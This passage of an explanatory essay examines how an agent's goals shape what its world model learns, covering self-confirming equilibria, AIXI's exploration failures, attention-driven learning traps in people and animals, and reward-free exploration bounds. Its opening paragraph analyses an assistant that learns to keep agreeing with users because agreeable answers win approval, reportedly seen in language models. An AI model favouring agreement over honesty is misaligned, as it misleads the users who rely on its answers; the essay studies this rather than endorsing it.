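Suppose users approve of 60% of agreeable answers and 80% of honest ones. An assistant that always agrees will estimate θ at 0.6, infer that honest answers would be approved only 40% of the time, and keep agreeing. An assistant that is always honest will estimate θ at 0.2 and stay honest. With a separate parameter for each kind of answer, and some experience of both, either assistant would choose honesty. If users approve of less than half of each kind, the assistant won't settle on either, because whichever kind it gives, it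 will come to infer that the other would be approved more often.

Xu and colleagues report that six families of language models behaved as their theory predicted. This doesn't establish that the language models confuse agreement with honesty as the single parameter does, since other flaws could produce similar behaviour.

### Places the agent never goes

A model that can represent the truth may still be wrong about anything the agent never tries. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) analyses equilibria in which each player does the best they can given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, because nobody does.

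Esponda and Pouzo show that their Berk–Nash equilibrium is always self-confirming if the model can represent the truth. If the data also allow only one set of predictions, including those about actions a player never takes, the equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, in which players' beliefs are all correct.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, give an example about inflation. A government values low unemployment at 2 and low inflation at 1. Unemployment will be low whatever the government does, but the government believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment. It therefore expects a payoff of 2 from high inflation and 1 from low inflation. It chooses high inflation and gets the 2 it expected, so nothing contradicts its belief, although low inflation would have brought 3.

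Now suppose the government values low inflation at 3 instead of 1. It would choose low inflation despite the unemployment it expected, and discover that unemployment stayed low. The change in its goals would have corrected its belief about how the economy works.

Patience can have a similar effect. Fudenberg and Levine simulated an agent that repeatedly chooses between a familiar option worth 0 and an untried option that either gains or loses 1. The untried option gains 60% of the time, but the agent initially expects 40%. An agent that values each period half as much as the one before never tries it. An agent that values each period 90% as much as the one before does try it, but sometimes returns permanently to the familiar option after a run of losses. On average, it spends about 51% of its time on the better option, with later periods counting for less. When the agent initially expects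 gains 25% of the time and the true rate is 75%, even the more patient agent never tries the new option.

Mistaken optimism is easier to correct than mistaken pessimism, because an agent that overrates an option will try it and discover the mistake. An agent that learns while pursuing a goal should therefore be too pessimistic more often than too optimistic about the things it has avoided.

Wrong beliefs about untried actions can cost people a lot. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Fudenberg and Levine compare what players earned with the most they could have earned, given how others really behaved. Responders lost money by knowingly rejecting low offers, but proposers lost three to five times as much because they didn't know how responders would react to different offers.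 Participants usually played only about ten rounds, so they had little reason to experiment.

### AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power

AIXI is a mathematical idealisation of a reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Roughly, it assigns a prior probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. As long as the real environment is computable, AIXI's model can represent it, so any lasting errors must come from gaps in the data it collects.

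In a standard version of AIXI, an environment has a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The weight doesn't depend on how much reward the environment offers. AIXI observes and predicts its rewards, but its updates don't favour environments with high rewards.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that AIXI's predictions are sure to converge to the truth only along the path it takes, so it learns to predict the rewards of its own policy but generally not those of actions it doesn't take. What an agent learns can therefore depend on its goals even with unlimited computing power and experience. Two AIXIs with the same prior but different rewards could follow different paths, and each one's predictions would be sure to become accurate only along its own path.

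Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can stop AIXI from exploring at all. They start with any policy a computer could follow, such as staying in the kitchen, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, it enters what they call "hell" and never receives reward again. Their prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture of environments a weight of ε/2, where ε is small.

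While the agent follows the policy, the hell environment and the usual mixture make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. The agent's probability for the hell environment stays at 1/(1 + ε), which is 91% if ε is 0.1. On a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent can then expect at most 0.09 from leaving the kitchen, so it will stay as long as it expects more than 0.1 from the kitchen. A cat with this prior could spend its life in a kitchen that fed it one day in five, even if the cellar below were full of food.

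This prior meets the formal requirements because it gives every environment in AIXI's class some probability. But it is contrived, since it builds a threat about reward into the agent's initial beliefs. Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, though they note that an attempt to define a natural prior failed. The wider problem can arise without such a contrived prior. In Fudenberg and Levine's simulations, ordinary pessimism and some impatience were enough to stop an agent from exploring.

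### What exploration repairs

Exploration means taking an action partly to find out what it does. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), exploration methods such as Thompson sampling can reduce AIXI's difficulty. A Thompson sampling agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, then acts for a while as though that environment were real. With the prior described above, it would pick something other than the hell environment about one time in eleven, and would eventually pick an environment in which leaving the kitchen is rewarded. A single reward after leaving would then rule out the hell environment.

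Exploration works best when no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter note that in a class of environments where a Bayesian agent can always recover from its actions, it eventually acts optimally without added exploration, provided that it looks further and further ahead. In other environments, exploring may be dangerous. One method that makes an agent's average performance approach the best possible requires it to take actions that it expects will lose a great deal of reward. An agent can even meet this standard by falling into a trap, where rewards are low but the best action is easy to learn.

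Exploration may also stop too soon. Fudenberg and Levine report that very patient players learn what happens one step off their usual path, but can keep false beliefs about what happens two or more steps away. A cat might try the cellar door often enough to learn what is behind it, but never try the coal chute at the far end of the cellar.

Trying one change at a time can reinforce a mistake. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, two countries attract a foreign investor by granting monopolies. If one country stops, the investor invests only in the other, and the first country's welfare falls from at least 3 to zero. If both stopped, the investor would stay in both, and each country's welfare would be 4. When only one country at a time occasionally experiments, the results make monopolies look necessary.

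Data on every action can still mislead an agent if others respond to its policy. Fudenberg and Levine describe a ruler who takes one of a peasant's four units of corn in peacetime and all four in wartime. War is as likely as peace, so the peasant expects to keep 1.5 units and plants the corn, since eating the seed would be worth only 1. The ruler's records cover both tax rates and show that the high one raises four times as much. But if the ruler adopts the high rate permanently, the peasant stops planting and revenue falls to zero, so the ruler will notice the mistake. The records were misleading because the peasant decides whether to plant based on the ruler's whole policy, and they contain only individual taxes.

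Exploration can't fix a misspecified model. Esponda and Pouzo point out that an agent's beliefs may be wrong, and depend on its own actions, "even if there is persistent experimentation". The hungry cat and the hot cat each visited both rooms but still learned different shared rates. If each had looked in the two rooms equally often, they would both have learned a shared rate of 0.6. Content independence would then hold, but both cats would expect too little food in the kitchen and too much in the cellar. They would need a second parameter to get both rooms right.

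## How does attention let goals shape what people and animals learn?

An agent's goal can change its data without changing where it goes, as it did for the two cats on the same route around the house. Suppose their owner now puts them side by side in the kitchen every morning. The creak of a cupboard just before the tin comes out and the click of the radiator a few minutes before it gets warm both reach both cats' ears.

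Attention then selects from what the senses deliver. The cold cat attends to the click and learns from what follows, so after a hundred mornings it expects warmth after a click. The hungry cat is listening for the cupboard, so the click never becomes part of the observation o in the loss formula and produces no prediction error or adjustment. The hungry cat's belief about the radiator remains its initial guess.

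### How attention and reward train each other

*The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations* (Vartak, Jeurissen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people learn about things they can see but don't attend to. Participants had to learn by trial and error how to respond to icons. Reward followed the attended and unattended icons equally often, but participants learned the right responses only for the icons they attended to. They may still have learned something about the unattended icons that didn't affect their responses.

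Outside the laboratory, people usually have to work out what deserves attention. *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* (Leong, Radulescu and colleagues, 2017) studied how they do it. On each trial, 25 participants chose one of three pictures, each of which combined a face, a landmark and a tool. In each game of 25 trials, only one category affected the chance of a reward. If it was tools, for example, a picture with a wrench might earn a reward 75% of the time, and pictures with other tools 25%. The researchers used eye tracking and brain scans to estimate how much attention each person gave each category.

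They then compared four models of how people learned. In the most successful one, attention affects both choice and learning:

V = φ₁v₁ + φ₂v₂ + φ₃v₃

vᵢ ← vᵢ + η φᵢ (r − V)

Here vᵢ is the learned value of one feature of the chosen picture, such as the wrench, and φᵢ is the share of attention that its category receives. V is the expected reward, r is the actual reward and η is the learning rate. If someone gives 80% of their attention to tools and 10% to faces, a reward changes the wrench's value eight times as much as the face's.

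This model predicted choices best for 21 of the 25 participants. Its estimates of value also matched activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and its prediction errors matched activity in the striatum. Earlier studies had linked these areas to the same quantities.

What people had learned also affected their attention. On 61% of trials, they attended most to the category that contained the feature they had come to value most. The figure was 72% when their attention was strongly focused and 49% when it was spread out. Success can't fully explain this pattern, even if people who had found the wrench kept looking at it, because the model also did best in the games that people failed to learn.

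A similar model works for rats. In *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species*, Bähner, Popov and colleagues (2025) gave rats two levers, each with a light and a loudspeaker above it. The rats had to discover which of eight rules earned a reward, such as following the click and ignoring the light. They tended to try one simple rule at a time, and when they started using a new one, they abruptly turned their heads towards the cue it involved. Once a rat found the right rule, its performance typically jumped within a single trial. Of the seven models compared, the one in which attention affects both choice and learning was the best for each of the 29 rats tested.

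The evidence from bumblebees is more mixed. In the first of two experiments in *Learning modifies attention during bumblebee visual search*, training made bees inspect rewarding flowers more. The second experiment retrained the same bees with a different reward. This didn't make them inspect rewarding flowers more, though their earlier experience still affected which flowers they inspected. Spaethe, Hutzenthaler and colleagues gave bumblebees several visual cues at once in *Bees flexibly adjust decision strategies to information content in a foraging task* (2026). According to a preLights summary of the preprint, *bumblebees flexibly adjust learning and decision strategies to sensory information content*, a colour that clearly predicted the reward stopped the bees from learning about pattern or shape. A bee looking for nectar can therefore learn little about a flower's shape when colour is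 enough to find the reward.

These experiments mostly measured what people and animals learned about rewards. A world model also has to predict things that bring no reward, and attention may not filter those in the same way.

### Voluntary and involuntary attention

Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of attention by what controls them. One is voluntary attention, which the brain's main reinforcement learning system controls just as it controls voluntary movements such as talking. This system uses valence, or how good or bad a thought seems, so attending to something becomes more likely if doing so has worked out well before. The animals in *Learning attentional templates for value-based decision-making* learned this way, using rewards to work out what to search for on a screen.

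Involuntary attention bypasses that system, as spasms and crying do. When someone's arm itches badly, they can hardly think about anything else. They may discard one unpleasant thought about the itch, but the next will be about it too, because the itch limits which thoughts can come up.

Byrnes explains anxiety in the same way. A parent whose child has missed a curfew imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder, without wanting any of them to be true. In an April 2026 revision, Byrnes compares the process to the reflex that turns a person's head towards a loud noise. An anxious person's attention jerks back to the feeling of anxiety, perhaps several times a second, and each jerk brings a burst of displeasure.

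Voluntary and involuntary attention can both make what an agent learns depend on what matters to it. Agents tend to turn voluntary attention away from thoughts that feel bad, but pain and fear force attention onto them. The anxious parent may learn a lot about the neighbourhood's dangers and little about its libraries. Innate drives would then have shaped the parent's world model without making it more comforting.

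### The loophole

As the wallet example showed, wanting something to be true doesn't directly change a model that learns by prediction. Byrnes argues that desires can still change it indirectly, because they control movement and voluntary attention, which control the training data. His example is someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. They can't sincerely believe it through willpower, but they can choose what to read, whom to talk to and what to dwell on.

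Suppose one in twenty news stories about some group involves violence. A reader who dislikes the group reads all of the violent stories and a tenth of the others. Violent stories then make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%, of what they read. A predictive learner that took these stories as typical would overestimate the share of violent stories about sevenfold, even if it made every update correctly. A reader who kept track of the stories they had skipped could correct for this, but they would have little memory of a story they hadn't read.

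Byrnes thinks that much motivated reasoning (reasoning that favours the conclusions people want) comes from avoidance of this kind. Doubting a belief might be unpleasant for someone, perhaps because they would lose their friends' respect. They know from experience that taking a good opposing argument seriously sometimes leads to doubt. People are good at planning ahead, so the prospect of doubt makes the argument unappealing before they have read it. They may avoid reading it even if they sincerely wish they were the sort of person who would.

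The same process can work on thoughts alone. Someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the open coconut in mind while searching for a first step that might lead to it. In Byrnes's theory, the valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts. If the open coconut contributes 3 and the effort of thinking subtracts 1, every half-formed plan has a valence of 2, which is enough to keep the search going.

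Suppose the same person has designed a widget and tries to imagine how it might fail. They have to keep the broken widget in mind throughout, and if it contributes −3, every thought in the search has a valence of −4. The person will tend not to start, or to stop at the first excuse. They could end up with five ideas for making the widget succeed and none about how it might break, even though their world model contained what they needed for both. Byrnes notes that organisations often have a separate "red team" look for flaws, whose members want the plan to fail.

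People don't always want to succeed. A small child told to pick up a bowl without help may make a show of being unable to lift it. The theory predicts that the child will be good at thinking of reasons the task is impossible and bad at thinking of ways to do it.

People can still form accurate beliefs about things they care about, despite this interference from their desires. Byrnes points out that hardly anyone fools themselves about whether they packed an umbrella. If they are wrong, they get wet, and reinforcement learning trains them to check. A wrong opinion about politics rarely has such direct consequences for the person who holds it. People can also learn to find mistakes less painful, or to take pride in finding them. If pride added 5 to the thought of the broken widget, the search for flaws would have a valence of 1 and would continue.

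The umbrella example depends on the consequence of a mistake being visible as well as immediate. People caught in the rain know what went wrong, but a shopper who doesn't buy an umbrella because it looks flimsy never learns that it would have lasted for years.

### Mistakes that avoidance protects

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a stove again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect after this observation. Their theoretical paper, *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argues that learning from experience could make people averse to risk and change, because learners repeat what has gone well and stop collecting information about what has gone badly. Researchers usually attribute this aversion to people's characters or to the culture of their organisations.

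*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) illustrates the effect with a weekly lecture series. If three in four lectures are good, and anyone whose first lecture is boring never returns, a quarter of newcomers will permanently believe the series is boring.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2020) extends the argument from learners who completely avoid whatever seems worse to those who only sample it less. Suppose there is food in the cellar half the time. After a few visits, half of a large group of cats estimate the chance at 0.3 and the other half at 0.7. The pessimists then double their total visits, while the optimists increase theirs tenfold. If the new visits match the true rate, the pessimists' estimate rises to 0.4 and the optimists' falls to 0.52, so the group's average falls from 0.5 to 0.46.

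Whether this is a mistake depends on the stakes. In the simulations in *Predator or provider?* (2022), wild animals that gave more weight to recent experience became more likely to avoid all humans if any were dangerous. Once they did, they could no longer learn that most humans were harmless. But if the dangerous ones are hunters, avoiding everyone may still help an animal survive.

Rich and Gureckis acknowledge that the basic hot stove effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which people have to learn about many related objects.

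*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) describes a computer game in which 88 students had to survive on a planet inhabited by beans. The 36 beans differed in shape and number of speckles. Eating a bean added or removed 10 units of energy, but students who left a bean alone learned nothing about it. After seeing each bean three times, they correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. During the game they had learned to avoid bad beans, while the share of good beans they ate hardly changed.

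The gap came mainly from missing data about rejected beans, rather than from stronger memories of bad experiences. A second experiment, with 208 students, showed half of them what each rejected bean would have done. If bad outcomes simply attracted more attention, these students should still have learned more about bad beans. Instead, they learned equally well about both kinds, while the gap remained large among students who saw results only for the beans they chose. *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning* (Eiser, Fazio and colleagues, 2003) found a similar pattern in a simple neural network, where painful memories could not be the cause.

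The fourth experiment comes closest to changing people's goals without changing the world. Good beans earned some of the 137 students 10 points and bad ones lost them 2, while for the other students good beans earned 2 and bad ones lost 10. The first group had more to gain from taking risks, and accepted 73% of the beans they saw, compared with 63% for the second group. Both groups learned about equally well overall, but the bias towards knowing the bad beans better was significantly smaller in the first group, so changing the beans' values changed which beans people were wrong about.

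The third experiment changed people's approach less directly. Between rounds, some of its 130 students helped a cartoon animal through a maze to food, while others helped one escape from a predator. The instructions also described the game as either winning points or not losing them. The students with the food mazes accepted 69% of beans and the others 56%, and the group that accepted more again had the smaller bias. When Fazio and colleagues controlled for the number of beans each student accepted, the groups no longer differed in bias.

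### Learning traps

Attention can make such mistakes much harder to correct. Rich and Gureckis call a false belief that survives extensive experience a learning trap. To show how one forms, their 2015 experiment asked 101 people to play a beekeeper who collects honey from hives. The cartoon bees varied in four features, and two of them together determined which bees were dangerous. For example, bees with two legs and single wings might sting, while all the others were friendly. Harvesting from friendly bees earned 2 cents, and a sting cost 10 cents.

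Suppose a player is stung by a two-legged bee and starts attending only to legs. Honey is worth 2 cents, a sting costs 10, and half of the two-legged bees are dangerous, so harvesting from one earns an average of (2 − 10)/2 = −4 cents. The player therefore avoids them all and never sees the evidence that wings matter too. If honey were worth 10 cents and a sting cost 2, the average would be +4 cents. The player would then keep visiting two-legged bees, even while attending only to legs, and would have many chances to notice that wings matter.

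Half the participants got feedback only when they harvested, and the rest got it every time. All then took a test without feedback.

| Measure | Feedback only after harvesting | Feedback every time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the test | 71.5% | 81.5% |
| Choices that fitted a rule based on one feature | 83% | 74% |
| Estimated share of dangerous hives (actually 25%) | 35.8% | 28.2% |
| People who identified the two relevant features | 22.9% | 40.4% |

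Someone who followed the true rule perfectly would match a one-feature rule 75% of the time, so the 83% suggests that many people had oversimplified the rule. The differences in the last two rows narrowly missed statistical significance. The two groups earned similar amounts on average, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested almost everything.

Simulations helped separate the causes. A model of human category learning went on avoiding some friendly bees indefinitely when it could narrow its attention and got feedback only on the bees it approached. This error disappeared when the model got feedback on every bee. It also nearly disappeared when the model couldn't narrow its attention, although the model then took longer to learn which bees to avoid. In another simulation, the model got as much feedback as in the first, but on randomly chosen trials, and the error didn't develop.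 The first model therefore had enough data, but its choices had excluded the observations that would have corrected it.

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) later found in experiments that people reliably fell into the trap, even after changes to the task that should have helped. Fewer than a quarter of those who got feedback only on what they approached learned the full rule, while most of those who got complete feedback learned it.

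Those results left open whether narrow attention caused the trap or was only a sign of it. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* reports two experiments with 324 people. In the first, eye tracking confirmed that people who fell into the trap had narrowed their gaze to one feature. In the second, making some features more conspicuous than others changed how many people fell into the trap, which is evidence that attention is a cause.

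People do sometimes seek out information that could correct them. In the first round of the bee game, participants who had to harvest to get feedback harvested more than those who got it either way. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026) found that people generally chose to learn about the options they were less sure of. But when they were very uncertain about everything, they preferred the options they already knew more about.

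### Do people also reason differently from the same evidence?

If people have seen and attended to the same things but still reach different conclusions, missing data can't explain the difference. It would suggest that goals or feelings affect how people interpret evidence, which threatens the independence of a world model more directly than missing data does.

Some of the best evidence comes from children. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) adapted the bee game to use blocks. Some blocks made a machine show a happy face and earned a star or sticker, while others made it show a sad face and took two away. Blocks varied in colour and pattern, and only one combination, such as white stripes, was bad. Only 10% of the 42 adults learned this rule, while 69% learned a simpler one based on colour or pattern alone.

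Among 64 children aged four to seven, 70% learned the full rule. The comparison with adults is skewed in the children's favor, because the researchers had excluded another 31 children whose answers didn't fit what they had seen. But children also explored more and learned better than adults in a third study that treated both age groups alike. They predicted, as adults did, that a block resembling a bad one would lose them rewards, but were more willing to try it anyway. Because exploring lost them stickers, the children in the second study finished with an average of 9.4, about the same as the adults' 9.6 stars, despite knowing the rule much better.

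In the fourth study, Liquin and Gopnik gave children the kind of evidence that adults typically collect, and vice versa. Each age group then learned like the other. In this task, at least, the age groups differed mainly in the data they gathered.

Neuroscience News' *Young Kids Avoid One Learning Trap That Often Snares Adults* describes research suggesting that young children avoid a learning trap because they can't yet focus their attention well. They keep noticing things that adults have learned to ignore, but they learn more slowly.

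After the bean game, students judged beans they had never seen. Fazio and colleagues found that they gave more weight to a new bean's resemblance to a bad bean than to a good one, even when they had seen every result in the game. In the first experiment, students called about 62% of the new beans bad, although as many were closest to a good bean as to a bad one. This was partly because they had learned less about good beans. But in the second experiment, students still leaned towards calling new beans bad after the researchers adjusted for this difference in learning, whether or not they had seen every result.

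That is evidence of biased inference, though not necessarily of wishful thinking, since nobody in the game wanted the new beans to be bad. The bias resembles the unequal learning rates for good and bad news in the earlier door example, but in the opposite direction.

Byrnes's account of motivated reasoning makes it harder to distinguish missing data from biased inference. Two engineers can read the same report on the widget and reach different conclusions because one of them wants it to work and stops looking for flaws. An experimenter who had given them identical reports would see this as biased inference. Yet each engineer may have updated correctly on every consideration that came to mind. Different considerations occurred to each of them, so the missing data were thoughts that one engineer had and the other did not.

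The AI company Conjecture interprets such cases differently. Its *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023) gives the example of someone whose colleague asks hard questions about a tool they want to build. The person's fondness for the tool was mixed with their factual beliefs about it from the start. On this view, beliefs and values are entangled by default, and people can separate them only with effort and for one topic at a time. Both accounts predict defensiveness, so defensiveness alone can't show which is right. An experiment to decide between them would have to control what people thought about as well as what they saw.

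### When bias is partly a misunderstanding

Some apparent bias may arise in the conversation between researchers and participants. The "affect heuristic" is people's tendency to answer specific questions by consulting a general feeling of liking or disliking. Finucane and colleagues used it to explain why people who called a technology beneficial tended to call it safe. They argued that in reality more dangerous technologies should tend to be more beneficial, because few people would keep using one that was both dangerous and useless.

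Byrnes accepts the results, which other researchers have replicated, but suspects that some participants took "beneficial" to mean good overall. People often tell each other what they approve of, and often phrase it as a factual claim, so this is a natural way to hear the question. Read this way, the question would lead anyone who thinks food preservatives are risky to rate them as less beneficial, even if their beliefs about preservatives are accurate, because risks make a technology less good overall. Time pressure would make this reading more likely, which could be why it strengthened the pattern.

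The same explanation works less well for the finding that reading a short argument about either the risks or the benefits of a technology tended to change people's ratings of both. Misunderstanding could account for some of that change, as could a sensible inference from one good quality to others. Neither requires that liking a technology distorts people's beliefs about it, and the ratings alone can't show how much each contributes.

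Misunderstanding is less likely to explain the learning traps. Rich and Gureckis asked what percentage of hives were dangerous, a question that makes it hard to express approval or disapproval, and people who had seen only the results of their own choices still guessed too high. The adults in Liquin and Gopnik's study didn't have to interpret a survey question when they decided which blocks to put on the machine, and they still left off 41% of the rewarding ones.

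## How much more experience does a model for every goal require?

An agent that explored its whole world could learn a model that serves any goal, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But it would spend time on places that an agent with a single goal could ignore. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much more experience it would need.

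The agent works in two phases. It first explores for a number of fixed-length episodes without seeing any rewards. It then receives a reward function and has to plan for it using only the data it already has. The reward function can be anything, even one that targets the weak points in the data. The agent succeeds if its plan earns, on average, within ε of the most any policy could earn.

### Exploring without a reward

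Jin and colleagues' agent explores by setting itself practice goals. For each state s and each step h of an episode, it defines a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is the one most likely to be in s at that step. The agent practises with an existing reinforcement learning algorithm and saves every policy it tries, changing each one so that it acts at random on reaching s. After practising for every state and step, it collects its data by repeatedly picking a saved policy at random and following it for an episode.

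The agent builds its world model by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. It then divides these counts by the number of times it tried that action in that state, just as the cats divided successes by attempts at each door. A standard planner combines the resulting proportions with any given reward function.

Some states are so hard to reach that they hardly affect the reward any policy can get. Jin and colleagues therefore guarantee coverage only of "significant" states, which at least one policy can reach with more than a very small probability. If there are S states, A actions and H steps in an episode, no policy takes any action in a significant state more than 2SAH times as often as that action occurs there in the data. The hungry cat's data had no such limit, because the cat neglected the cellar.

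### The price

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Jin and colleagues prove that their agent needs at most this many episodes of exploration:

H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε

In the worst case, any method that prepares an agent for every goal provably needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes. An agent that knows its reward function from the start needs only about SAH²/ε². Preparing for every goal therefore takes at least about S times as much experience as learning to pursue one.

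Suppose a house has 100 places where a cat can be and four possible moves from each, and an episode is a morning of ten moves. The most a cat can earn in a morning is 10, and its plans should come within 0.2 of the best possible. The formula for one known goal gives 100 × 4 × 10²/0.2², or 1 million mornings, and the formula for any goal gives 100 million. Because the formulas leave out constants, the ratio between these figures is more informative than either one. The formulas also describe the hardest possible house of this size, and a real house is much easier to learn because a door usually leads to the same room every time.

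The extra factor of S comes from how much the agent has to know about each action. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms, all equally likely, and the cat tries it 10,000 times. If the cat knows it wants food and knows which 50 rooms have it, it only has to estimate one number, the chance of ending up in one of those rooms. Its estimate will typically be off by about 0.004.

A cat that doesn't know its goal has to estimate 100 probabilities. Someone could wait until the cat had finished exploring and then put food in exactly the rooms whose probabilities it had overestimated. The small errors would then add up, and the cat would overestimate its chance of finding food by about 0.04. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries, so reducing it to 0.004 would take 100 times as many tries.

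Jin and colleagues' lower bound uses a world with many such actions. The agent can reliably reach any of a large number of junctions, where each action leads to a shared set of end states with nearly equal probabilities. One factor of S comes from the number of junctions and the other from the number of end states. The agent then stays in its end state and collects the same reward at every remaining step, so a small mistake at the junction can reduce its total reward by up to H times the loss in a single step.

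### Later improvements

Researchers have since lowered the upper bound. In *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020) dropped the practice goals and had the agent directly reduce its uncertainty about the value of any policy under any reward, which lowered H⁵ to H⁴. Ménard and colleagues then reached S²AH³/ε². In the 100-place house, the number of mornings guaranteed to be enough falls from about 20 quadrillion to about 1 billion. Most of the reduction comes from removing the second term of the original bound. In this house, that term is larger than the first unless ε is below one millionth.

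Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that no method can do better than S²AH³/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms, if the effects of actions can change from one step of an episode to the next. A single known goal requires SAH³/ε² in such worlds, so the extra factor of S is unavoidable.

| What the agent must be ready for | Effects of actions stay the same | Effects can change from step to step |
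|---|---|---|
| One goal, known from the start | SAH²/ε² (1 million mornings) | SAH³/ε² (10 million) |
| Any goal, named after exploration | S²AH²/ε² (100 million) | S²AH³/ε² (1 billion) |

Listing the possible goals in advance can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs. For each action, the agent then estimates only one number per goal, and the chance that at least one estimate is badly wrong grows slowly with the length of the list. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method that needs experience in proportion to the logarithm of the number of goals, so preparing for a million goals takes only twice as much experience as preparing for a thousand.

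Ridel and Cohen's method needs about SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε episodes for a list of moderate length. The first term is the number needed for a single known goal. In the 100-place house, the second term is larger unless ε is below 0.001, so the full saving applies only when plans have to be extremely accurate. Their agent explores by rewarding itself for actions it has rarely tried, and the list affects only how long it collects data.

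### What the guarantee assumes

These results show that an agent can learn a reusable model by gathering more experience. Because the agent doesn't know its later goal while it explores, that goal can't affect its data. Two agents that will later have different goals therefore learn the same model, apart from chance differences, and each can use it to find a policy within ε of optimal for its own goal.

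The guarantee assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent always knows which one it is in. What happens next can depend only on the current state, the action and the step. The world must also work the same way after exploration as before. Finally, the agent starts over after every episode, so nothing it tries does lasting harm, unlike in the environments that trapped AIXI.

The later goal also has to be about the states the agent recorded. If the cat records which room it is in but not whether the radiator is on, it can't use its data to plan how to find a warm radiator, however long it explored.

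Most interesting worlds have far too many states to visit one by one. Some bounds depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a bound of d³H⁶/ε² for one class of such worlds, where d is the number of features. According to *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022), reward-free learning needs no more experience than learning for one goal in linear Markov decision processes, where weighted sums of known features give the probability of each next state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to more flexible models that generalise between similar states. In each case, someone has to supply features or a measure of similarity that suits the world.

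### Agents that seek surprise

An agent that sees through a camera can't practise reaching every possible image. It needs a way to choose where to go that takes less experience, such as seeking out what is new to it or what it is uncertain about.

Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, put a simulated agent in a room with one or two simple objects that it could push and turn. In one version, the agent's world model inferred an action from images taken before and after it. A second network, the self-model, learned to predict how large the world model's errors would be over the next few steps. The agent favoured actions for which the self-model predicted large errors.

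The agent first learned how its own movements changed what it saw. Its errors fell, then rose again as it turned to the objects, which were harder to predict. Haber and colleagues found that it was playing with an object in 61% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random. Its model identified the force on an object 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the random agent's model. The visual features it had learned were also better for telling 16 shapes apart (28.5% accuracy, compared with 12.3%). On ordinary movement, its model was almost as accurate as the random agent's, identifying forward speed 95.3% of the time, compared with 96.0%.

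Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, looks for surprises before they happen. Alongside its world model, it trains five small networks to predict the next observation's embedding. They start with different parameters and see the data in different orders, so they disagree about unfamiliar situations. The agent's reward while exploring is the variance of their predictions:

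D(s, a) = Σ (μₖ − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

Here μₖ is the prediction of network k, μ̄ is the average prediction and K is the number of networks. The agent uses its world model to plan a route to places where D should be high. After it has explored, researchers give it a reward function and it learns a policy entirely inside the model.

On 20 simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore almost matched Dreamer, which had received each task's rewards all along. Sekar and colleagues then tested how well a model learned for one goal serves others. They trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, then tested it on running backwards and on flipping forwards and backwards. Although the cheetah's body and the ground stayed the same, Dreamer did about as badly as an agent that had explored at random, while Plan2Explore did much better on all three new tasks. The data Dreamer collected may not fully explain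 its poor results, because its model also learned to predict the reward for running forwards.

### The same learner with different data

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of the data in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*. In their procedure, ExORL, an agent collects data without a task, researchers label every step with the reward for some task, and a standard algorithm learns a policy from the labelled data without acting in the world again. They could therefore train the same algorithm on data from an agent that had explored freely or from one that had practised a single task.

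In one comparison using a simulated two-legged walker, data from an agent that had practised standing were good for learning to stand but poor for learning to walk, run or flip. Average performance across all four tasks was 106% higher with the exploratory data than with the standing data. The learner had no explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the exploratory data were reusable but only suggests that a model trained on them would be too.

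When Yarats and colleagues replaced a quarter of the single-task data with exploratory data, the learner did nearly as well on new tasks as it did with exploratory data alone. Rewarding an agent both for doing its task and for finding novelty was less reliable. It helped a walker trained to stand learn to walk, but it didn't help a cheetah trained to run forwards learn to run backwards. Standing is part of walking, whereas running backwards involves very different movements from running forwards.

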